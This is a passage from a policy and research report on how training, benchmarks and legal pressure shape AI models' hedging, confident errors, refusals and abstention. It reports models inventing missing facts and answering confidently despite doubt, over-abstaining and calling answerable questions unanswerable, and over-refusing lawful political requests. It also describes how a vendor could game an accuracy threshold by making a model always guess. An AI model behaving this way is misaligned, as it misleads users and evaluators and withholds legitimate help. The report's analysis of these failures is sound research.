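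Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. They tested four models from 2025, so Gemini alone should have raised the average to about 10%. The figures for written questions are therefore better evidence of how far disclaimers have declined.

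During the same period, Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT, noyb filed two complaints against OpenAI, and Jake Moffatt won his claim against Air Canada. The study is therefore evidence against the simple claim that growing legal risk makes models add more warnings. But it doesn't show that legal risk has no effect, for several reasons:

- **Developers may have moved the warnings.** The researchers used the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen a notice under a chat window or in the terms of service.
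- **The count left out other cautious language.** A recommendation to see a doctor did not count, and the researchers did not measure hedges on particular claims.
- **Better models may need fewer warnings.** On the images, models with higher diagnostic accuracy tended to give fewer disclaimers. Developers may also have removed warnings because users disliked them, but the study could not determine the cause.
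- **The tests ended in April 2025.** The *Walters* decision, which gave OpenAI credit for its warnings, came in May.

Medical disclaimers have not disappeared either. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* describes frequent warnings in replies to requests for homeopathic remedies. The warnings varied between chatbots and dates, and this variation seemed to depend more on software changes than on the patient's complaint. The paper suggests that such warnings may protect companies from liability, but that inconsistent ones are unlikely to improve users' trust or health.

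### Is it better to hedge everything?

Hedging every answer is easy for a company because it requires no estimate of confidence, and some courts give weight to warnings. Such hedging can also help readers if the model is inaccurate enough, as random hedges did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the AI was right only half the time.

The same experiment suggests that this benefit would disappear with a better model. First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same, random hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss was 11.7, which puts the threshold at about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people would probably react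 differently to an AI they knew to be reliable. Still, they show that uninformative hedges can make people reject correct answers.

Hedging everything also wastes the reader's effort. Suppose she has time to check 30 of the 100 answers. If the model hedges only the 30% group, she can check those answers and find 21 of the 32 errors. If it hedges all 100, she has to choose at random and will find about 10.

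People may also stop taking hedges seriously if they think a company uses them to protect itself. A few participants in the medical experiment explained the hedges this way, and one wrote that the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility". Participants who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers were also less willing to use the system, so a company that hedged everything might lose customers without making those who stayed better informed.

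A company can keep a general disclaimer for legal reasons and reserve hedges for doubtful claims. A law that required a hedge on every answer would remove that option. Kim and colleagues advise regulators to avoid blanket requirements to express uncertainty, at least until there is more research.

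## What makes models state wrong answers confidently?

Models were already stating guesses as facts before the US government began to require truthful models in 2025, so accuracy mandates can't be the main cause. The later stages of training tend to make a model surer of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, and popular tests give no credit for "I don't know". A mandate could add to this pressure to guess if officials graded models the way developers often do.

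### What popular tests reward

On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests featured on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The ten tests cover areas including graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer that looks helpful.

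Some tests do reward doubt. One social bias test includes questions where the right answer is that the information given isn't enough to tell. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, uses accuracy for its main ranking but also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models in 2025.

The next table shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. It compares Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini.

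| Model | Instruction | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without instructions, o4-mini gave about 5 more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini, and 56 more wrong ones. It got more right only because it guessed more; when both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead. The figures that Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card show the same pattern. There, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while the newer model was right on 22% and wrong on 26%.

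The survey shows what the tests reward, but not how strongly developers respond to those rewards. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, argue that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so the scores shape the model even if nobody trains on the test itself. This is plausible, but GPT-5-mini is a counterexample, because OpenAI released it after o4-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy.

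### How preference training can reward a confident tone

Once a base model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. A person, or another model standing in for one, chooses the better reply.
3. The training software makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose a rater without access to the staff directory is comparing two replies, "Ruth Pellow took her doctorate at Manchester" and "I don't know where she took her doctorate". The rater may choose the first because it answers the question. If enough raters do this, training rewards definite answers even when they are guesses. Participants in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues were less willing to use an AI that said "I'm not sure", which suggests that raters might mark down such replies too.

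The usual mathematics adds a second cause, which doesn't depend on the raters' taste. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, the penalty for each pair of replies is

log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m measures how far training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected reply. The penalty is 0.31 when m is 1, 0.05 when m is 3 and 0.007 when m is 5. It never reaches zero, so the software can always reduce it a little by widening the gap further, and nothing in the formula depends on how good the evidence for the chosen reply was.

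*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a related explanation, "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences leads a model to concentrate its probability on one answer even when others might be correct.

### Calibration before and after training

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of further training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated a larger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each correct final answer. In distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned from the larger model's probabilities for every token.

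The researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities before the model began to reason and after it finished. Here the AUC measures how well initial confidence separates the problems the model can solve from the rest, and 0.5 again means chance. The last two columns give accuracy when the model attempts each problem many times and the answer is chosen by a vote across those attempts.

| Training | AUC before reasoning | All attempts vote (%) | Most confident 10% vote (%) |
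|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.59 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Before reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. After reasoning, it was the only trained model whose confidence helped identify the correct solutions. Further training therefore doesn't harm confidence estimates in every respect, but a model can rank its answers well and still be too confident in all of them. The original model had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show what the earlier stages did.

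Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 trivia and PopQA questions to five base models and to the chat versions made from them. They counted an answer as nearly certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models gave nearly certain wrong answers to 0.2% to 0.5% of questions, and the chat versions did so for 2.5% to 9.3%.

For one family, Tulu 3, the developers have published the model after each stage of training. The last column is calculated from the other two.

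| Stage | Nearly certain and correct (% of questions) | Nearly certain and wrong (% of questions) | Wrong among nearly certain answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 0.3 | 4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3 | 1.2 | 8 |
| After preference training | 21.3 | 2.8 | 12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 3.8 | 13 |

Nearly certain errors grew almost fourteenfold, but this exaggerates the damage, because nearly certain correct answers also almost quadrupled. The last column is a fairer measure. Huang and colleagues treat the average probability as the model's confidence. By that measure, a calibrated model should get no more than 5% of these answers wrong. The finished model exceeded that limit, although the base model had not.

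Other findings in *The Alignment Paradox* deserve some caution. In one table, nearly certain errors by Qwen3-8B rise from 50 to 1,768, and in another from 92 to 924. The tables also conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in errors to changes in the models' internal numbers rather than to the chat format of the questions. Yet removing that format eliminated more than half of the increase for two of the three models they checked. Without it, all three still made at least four times as many nearly certain errors as their base models.

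The best evidence that the training formula itself matters comes from an experiment that limited how far preference training could widen the gap between replies. The limit reduced the errors Mistral-7B made with near certainty by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, without hurting its results on general reasoning tests.

Studies agree that preference training makes models overconfident, but they disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning does too. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model in several ways on the same data and found that supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. In the Tulu 3 results, supervised fine-tuning had already doubled the share of nearly certain answers that were wrong. On multiple-choice questions, Moon also found that preference training makes models overconfident. *Calibration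 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the general problem comes from grading, because training improves what developers measure and they seldom measure calibration.

These studies all measure probabilities rather than wording. The chat models that Yona and colleagues tested almost never hedged unless asked to, so a user might see the same unhedged sentence whether the model's confidence was 40% or 99%. Distorted probabilities mainly hurt developers who want to filter out doubtful answers. They also make asking a question twice a less reliable way to catch errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled more answers to questions that models had gotten wrong with near certainty, the models repeated the same false answer about 68% of the time.

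### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to reason well by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that these models notice less often than models without this training that a question has no answer.

Their benchmark combines 20 sets of questions and includes more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. These fall into six groups:

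- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions based on a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions that leave out a necessary fact
- questions whose intent is unclear

For instance, someone says a vet prescribed her dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers also made new questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Pointing out the missing fact or giving a partial answer with caveats counted as abstaining.

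Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced correct abstentions by 24% on average, and abstention declined even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on. Letting the models reason for longer generally made abstention worse, although it improved accuracy on answerable problems. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the models often invented it. Some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

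The Tulu 3 checkpoints help locate the cause. Post-training overall improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, though not on those with missing facts. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made abstention worse. One would expect this from a reward that gives nothing for "I don't know". If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for recognizing a question without one.

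The comparison of reasoning and chat models rests on only two pairs, but later work points the same way:

- *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they could recognise unsolvable problems, although they failed to say so.
- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with an image. Higher reasoning settings made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models abstain less. Across six leading models, abstention was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.
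- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. As its title states, rewarding more economical reasoning improved abstention, so the fault depends on how developers train for reasoning and is not inherent in it.

### When "unknown" is just another option

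A model that rarely abstains unprompted may abstain far too readily when the prompt offers the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three recent models 1,000 logic questions, each with a definite answer of true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The same change had little effect on ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions.

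When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a meaningless word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing, and Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but were biased against doing so. This is only partly fair, because the models had got about 79% of all the questions right without the extra option, so they tended to decline the harder ones. A model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain if an error loses three points, but answer if an error loses one point or nothing. The prompts did not mention a penalty, so these models probably abstained too much.

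When the models were prompted to explain why they had abstained, their explanations described the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had an answer. A model can therefore make a confident mistake even when it abstains, by presenting a question it can't answer as one that has no answer.

### How often do current models answer wrongly?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to test models' factual knowledge in areas such as law, health, business and software. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining doesn't change the score, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident.

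The error rates in the next table are accuracy minus the net score, and may be off by about a point because of rounding. The last column is the remainder, which includes partial answers. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the current version of the test, while those for Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models come from earlier rankings.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partial (%) |
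|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 |

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rows are therefore not strictly comparable, but Fable 5.2's lead cannot be due to an easier test.

The two Gemini models show the same pattern as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3.1 gave about one fewer correct answer and 18 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 3. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone would still rank Gemini 3 higher.

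Fable 5.2 instead improved by answering more questions correctly. It made half as many errors as Fable 5.1 and declined about as often. When it can't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time (12 of 21) rather than declining or answering partly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, 4%. A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, which means it declines or only partly answers nearly all the questions it can't get right.

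Whether an error rate of 12% is acceptable depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.2 would score 43 points per 100 questions if each error lost 3 points, but −29 if each lost 9, which is worse than declining every question. Telling the model about the higher penalty might not help enough, since earlier frontier models still answered too often when told the penalty. Moon's small models had the same problem on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA.

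These figures include all wrong answers, whether hedged with "I think" or stated flatly, so they don't measure confidence.

### How a law could reward guessing

Language models stated wrong answers confidently before the rules that might encourage this existed. Moon cites 2022 research in which models trained on human feedback already looked miscalibrated, and OpenAI released o4-mini three months before the president signed the truth-seeking order. Ordinary training and grading are therefore enough to produce confident errors, but the law could make them more common in at least two ways.

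An official who has to set a minimum accuracy threshold, as at the Department of Energy, might measure only the share of correct answers. If hurried, the official would probably use a well-known test, and most of those give no credit for abstaining. The government's contracts would then create the same incentives as the leaderboards, perhaps without the government noticing.

If an agency required at least 20% correct answers on SimpleQA, o4-mini would pass with 20.6% and GPT-5-mini would fail with 16.0%, based on the results above. The vendor of GPT-5-mini could make it pass by instructing it to always guess, which would be much faster and cheaper than retraining it to know more. Its accuracy would rise to 21.8%, but its error rate would rise from 20.8% to 76.7%.

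An official might also treat doubt about a settled question as evasion. The truth-seeking principle's wording on uncertainty doesn't cover facts that are settled but unknown to the model, such as where Ruth Pellow studied. An official who has read the staff directory could therefore mark "I'm not sure, possibly Leeds" as a failure to state a fact. If the official gives one point for an unhedged correct answer and none for a hedged answer or an error, a model that is 15% confident in Leeds averages 0.15 points by stating it as fact and zero by hedging.

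Both arguments are predictions about how officials might apply the rules. The disputes that have reached courts and regulators mostly discourage confident errors instead. Walters, Starbuck, Moffatt and the Munich publishers all complained about false statements, and noyb objected that ChatGPT invented a date of birth instead of admitting ignorance. The written rule that comes closest to penalising doubt is China's 5% limit on refusals, if testers count "I don't know" as a refusal.

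The trend in the test results also doesn't suggest that the law strongly encouraged models to guess. In November 2025, four months after the order, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that frontier models answered its questions correctly only slightly more often than wrongly. A year later, the best model gave more than six correct answers for each wrong one. But models also became much more knowledgeable that year, which could have hidden a modest effect of the law.

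A cleaner test would compare a model's government version with its public version on the same questions. If accuracy thresholds encourage guessing, the government version should abstain less and make more errors. When both versions have to answer every question, they should be about equally accurate. Agencies can already ask vendors for the system prompt and could easily check it for an instruction to always guess.

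## How have companies changed their models under legal pressure?

When someone complains about a false answer, the company often blocks that answer or withdraws the product that gave it. Fewer complaints are known to have led to a better answer, and the clearest case comes from the Munich lawsuit over AI Overviews. Most of this evidence is single incidents in which a product changed after a complaint, and the company may have had other reasons to change it. Larger studies compare Chinese models with models from elsewhere, but they mainly measure political censorship.

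### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that certain names made ChatGPT stop with an error. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media tested three of the names and found that typing one anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced the reply "I'm unable to produce a response".

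Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person whose name was blocked in ChatGPT. He complained in March 2023 about false statements ChatGPT had made about him, and later settled with OpenAI out of court. In a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the journalist Benj Edwards dates the block to April 2023, after the settlement. He describes it as a hard-coded filter that prevents ChatGPT from inventing false information about people. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he explains that the filter stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

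Turley, a law professor, had also written that ChatGPT defamed him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), he reports that his name had caused an error for more than a year.

The sequence of events fits a legal explanation for both men, but is better documented for Hood. Techdirt objected that Edwards was only speculating about the cause. Sandra Wachter, the Oxford professor who has proposed a legal duty to tell the truth, said only that she "could assume" legal trouble was a consideration, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The explanation is weaker for David Mayer, because OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged his name by mistake.

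The filter did not make the model more accurate. Willison notes that it affected only the consumer apps, so developers using the same model through OpenAI's API could still receive a false statement about Hood. In the apps, it blocked true statements along with false ones. Users could not ask about Turley's published work or about any other person named David Mayer. Eugene Volokh proposes handling complaints with a filter that looks for the false accusation, which is harder to build but would let most correct answers through.

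Users couldn't tell from the error message whether the model lacked information or OpenAI had blocked the name, so the message wasn't an honest abstention either.

### The withdrawal of Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google models that developers can download and build into their own software. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn said Gemma had generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against her. In a letter to Google, Blackburn (2025) demanded a detailed explanation by November 6. She also alleged a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives.

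Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out its models. According to Outlook Business, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had not intended. Developers could still use the model through programming interfaces.

According to a second letter from Blackburn (2025), dated November 19, Google had told her that hallucinations are unavoidable in all language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. She rejected both points and said that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. Removing it from AI Studio did not correct those copies.

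The complaint almost certainly prompted the withdrawal, though it is less clear whether Google was responding to the law. Google had both political and legal reasons to act. Blackburn's letter was not a lawsuit, but a senator can call hearings and propose legislation, and Robby Starbuck had sued Google for defamation on October 22.

Withdrawing Gemma from one website resembles the policy of answering nothing in the 100-question example. Google lost little by doing so if, as it maintained, Gemma was never meant to answer the public's factual questions. It would have lost far more by withdrawing its main chatbot, so the case doesn't show that it would withdraw that too.

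### Health summaries that disappeared

In January 2026, Google removed some health-related AI Overviews after The Guardian investigated them. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), the removed summaries appeared in two searches, for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and of "liver function tests". The summaries gave ranges without explaining that normal ranges depend on factors such as age, sex and ethnicity.

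Google stopped showing a summary for the two searches rather than improving it by adding those conditions. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) found that Google had removed summaries only for those specific phrases. Slightly reworded searches could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

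The pressure here came from a newspaper, and no legal demand appears in these reports. Google still responded much as OpenAI did to Hood. Bad publicity alone can make a company block an answer, so when a complaint brings both publicity and a legal threat, as Blackburn's and Hood's did, the block that follows is weaker evidence of the law's effect.

### When complaints did and did not improve an answer

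The Munich publishers got a corrected answer before the court ruled. They complained on February 2, 2026, and three weeks later Google emailed to ask for more information. According to LG München I, by the time of the judgment, searches for the publisher and the word for "scam" produced a different text, which expressly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

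The warning is better than a block because it corrects the specific error and still helps someone who has received a suspicious invoice from the other company. It also shows that a company can sometimes fix a false statement about a named business without suppressing the name.

Google attributed the change to a revision "through machine learning" and argued that the court no longer needed to intervene. That description doesn't show whether anyone aimed the revision at this complaint. AI Overviews also vary without any complaint. The two January overviews in the case, six days apart, already differed in how firmly they stated the accusation. The complaint plausibly caused the correction, but ordinary variation or a general update could have too.

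General updates can fix an individual's problem. ChatGPT stopped calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web when someone asked about a person. OpenAI made this change before noyb filed its complaint for Holmen in March 2025, so that complaint can't have caused it, although earlier complaints from other people may have encouraged OpenAI to add the feature.

Starbuck's lawsuit, by contrast, alleges that two formal complaints to Google did not stop the false statements. The first of the 22 statements he is suing over appeared two days after his second letter reached Google's legal department. Adams lists 17 from August 2025, one from September and four from October. If the allegations are true, the false statements continued for at least two months after the second letter.

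The apparent decline after August is not evidence of improvement, because nobody has published how often people asked about Starbuck each month. The numbers may only reflect when he or others were checking. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a Google spokesperson who said that most of the allegations concerned hallucinations by Bard, which Google had addressed in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the list in the decision, because all 22 statements date from 2025 and Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024.

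After the Munich ruling, Google told reporters that it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews and would appeal (Security Management, 2026). It also repeated an argument the court had rejected, that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026). These statements are a poor guide to what Google's engineers are doing, because announcing a change during an appeal could look like an admission.

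### New terms, same answers

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. PPC Land reports that archived screenshots from March 2025 show the same restriction. In autumn 2025, however, reports spread that a policy update effective October 29 had banned ChatGPT from giving medical, legal or financial advice. According to the list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), that update created one set of policies for all of the company's products.

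Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, denied that the terms or the model's behavior had changed (Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) agrees that the update mostly changed the wording, and notes that ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked. It interprets the terms as part of OpenAI's effort to protect itself from liability.

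If that interpretation is right, the terms work like the disclaimer defence in the payoff model, and ChatGPT would probably keep answering. Sharma and colleagues measured a steep fall in medical disclaimers up to April 2025, which also suggests that a company's terms can be cautious even when its model's answers are not.

### Election questions

Ahead of the 2024 elections, Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict the election-related questions Bard answered, citing "an abundance of caution". Users who asked Gemini, Bard's successor, about candidates were told to try Google Search instead.

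This kind of refusal depends on the topic rather than the model's confidence. Gemini could have 99% confidence in a candidate's name and still decline to give it. Legal risk may have contributed, but a company would also want to avoid accusations of influencing an election. Google's explanation doesn't separate the two motives, so the case is weak evidence about accuracy mandates.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages and attributed the high refusal rate of Gemini's user interface to its safety filters. The study's refusal counts may include honest abstentions, since some of the counted replies came from models that said they did not know the politician.

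### Chinese models and political questions

Researchers have measured refusals more systematically in Chinese models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government has censored, along with 30 less sensitive topics.

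When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed every key fact, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

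Pan and Xu considered two other explanations for the gap:

- **Training data.** Chinese text already reflects decades of censorship. If this were the whole explanation, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.
- **Technical ability or commercial aims.** These should affect harmless questions too. On the 30 less sensitive topics, the gap was much smaller.

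ChatGLM, which came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But it came from a different organisation, with academic origins, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that this might explain the difference. They say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

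More direct evidence of official pressure comes from the regulator's own account of a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu quote. According to the regulator, companies strengthened their filters for sensitive content and improved their models' ability to block political and pornographic material. The account links a government demand to changes in products, though the regulator has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success.

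A later experiment comes closer to isolating what triggers a refusal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. They kept each request the same and changed only the place names and the word for the government. These are the refusal rates in English:

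| Models | Set in China (%) | Set in a foreign democracy (%) | Set in a fictional place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Moving a request from a foreign country to China raised refusals by 62 percentage points in the Chinese models and by 23 points in the American ones. At least part of the American increase must come from something other than Chinese regulation, such as training data or general caution about a sensitive subject. The same factors may affect the Chinese models, so it would be wrong to attribute all 62 points to Chinese law.

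The experiment provides good evidence of content control but hardly any about accuracy. A company that fears penalties for errors can be expected to make its model refuse questions it would probably get wrong. But Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city and declined to give the same help for Chinese cities, though the task was almost equally difficult.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise other people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%). This was true even when the activity supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that the authorities worry more about collective action than about criticism. A rule against false statements would give a company no reason to treat a pro-government rally as risky.

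The models' errors support the same conclusion. An accuracy mandate would penalise the false biography of Liu Xiaobo more than a refusal or a correct answer. Under a ban on sensitive content, the false biography may be safer for the company than an accurate one.

Counting refusals can give a misleading measure of an accuracy mandate's effects. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, and a count of explicit refusals would have missed them. Pan and Xu's method has the opposite weakness. It counts short replies containing "I do not know" as refusals, so it cannot separate censorship from admitted ignorance.

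American models, like Chinese ones, sometimes apply a government's restrictions abroad. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for flyers and poems criticising governments. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers sent the same prompts from Australia about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with more permissive ones. American models sometimes behaved as if the restrictive laws also applied in Australia. Legal pressure is not an obvious explanation, since the user was outside the countries with those laws.

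### How strong is the evidence?

The next table grades each case by how well it supports the claim that outside pressure caused the change. Grades are higher if the change closely followed a complaint and affected little else, and lower if the company had other likely reasons for it.

| Case | Change | Support for a causal claim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood's name | Complete block in ChatGPT's apps | Fairly strong | The link to his settlement comes from a journalist, not OpenAI |
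| Other blocked names | Complete block in ChatGPT's apps | Moderate for Turley, weak for Mayer | OpenAI called Mayer's block a mistake |
| Gemma | Withdrawal from AI Studio | Strong | Political pressure may have mattered more than legal risk |
| Liver-test summaries | Removal for two searches | Strong for press pressure, none for law | No known legal demand |
| Munich publisher | Corrected summary | Moderate | Summaries also change without complaints |
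| Starbuck's letters | No lasting correction, by his account | None | The court has not tested his allegations |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Reorganised terms | Weak | The restriction was already there in March 2025 |
| Election questions | Refusal by topic | Weak | Google also had its reputation to protect |
| Chinese models | Refusals on political subjects | Moderate for content rules, none for accuracy mandates | Training data and differences between companies |

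Blocks are also easier to notice than corrections, because an error message attracts journalists and a chatbot that stops repeating a false claim does not. The Munich correction is public only because a court described it. Blocking may therefore be a less common response to complaints than the known cases suggest.

### What a proper comparison would need

To measure the effect of a legal demand, a researcher would need answers from before it as well as after. One could ask a chatbot about 50 people who later complain and 50 similar people who don't, and repeat the same questions afterwards. The estimated effect is

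(after − before, for people who complained) − (after − before, for the others).

Suppose false accusations fall from 20% to 5% of answers about the first group and from 20% to 12% of answers about the second. General updates to the model would probably account for 8 percentage points of the first group's 15-point drop, and the complaints for the other 7.

The chatbot's initial error rate has to be similar for the second group and the people who complained. People tend to complain after they see an unusually bad answer, and the next answer is likely to be better whatever the company does. Matching the groups' error rates would reduce this problem.

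Each question also has to be asked many times. If a chatbot makes a false accusation in 5% of its answers, asking ten times will miss it about 60% of the time, and asking 100 times less than 1%. A single clean answer after a complaint, like the new overview in Munich, can't show that the false one won't come back.

The researcher would have to record correct answers, hedges, abstentions and error messages separately from false statements. Blocking Hood's name and correcting the error would both reduce false accusations to zero, but only the correction would preserve true answers about him. Testing both the consumer app and the programming interface would show whether the company had changed the model or only added a filter.

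The US procurement rules could allow such a study, because agencies will add the truth-seeking terms to their existing contracts at different times, as each contract comes up for extension. If a vendor's model starts to guess or refuse more often at each agency soon after that agency adopts the terms, a general update would be an unlikely explanation.

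## How could a rule reward calibrated honesty?

To reward calibrated honesty, a rule has to penalize unfounded answers, needless refusals and uninformative hedges. No existing rule penalizes all three. Two academic proposals go further than current law. One would judge individual statements, and the other would change how companies build their models. Calibration research suggests other designs that are easier to measure, though a developer could game each of them.

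### Judging statements for negligence

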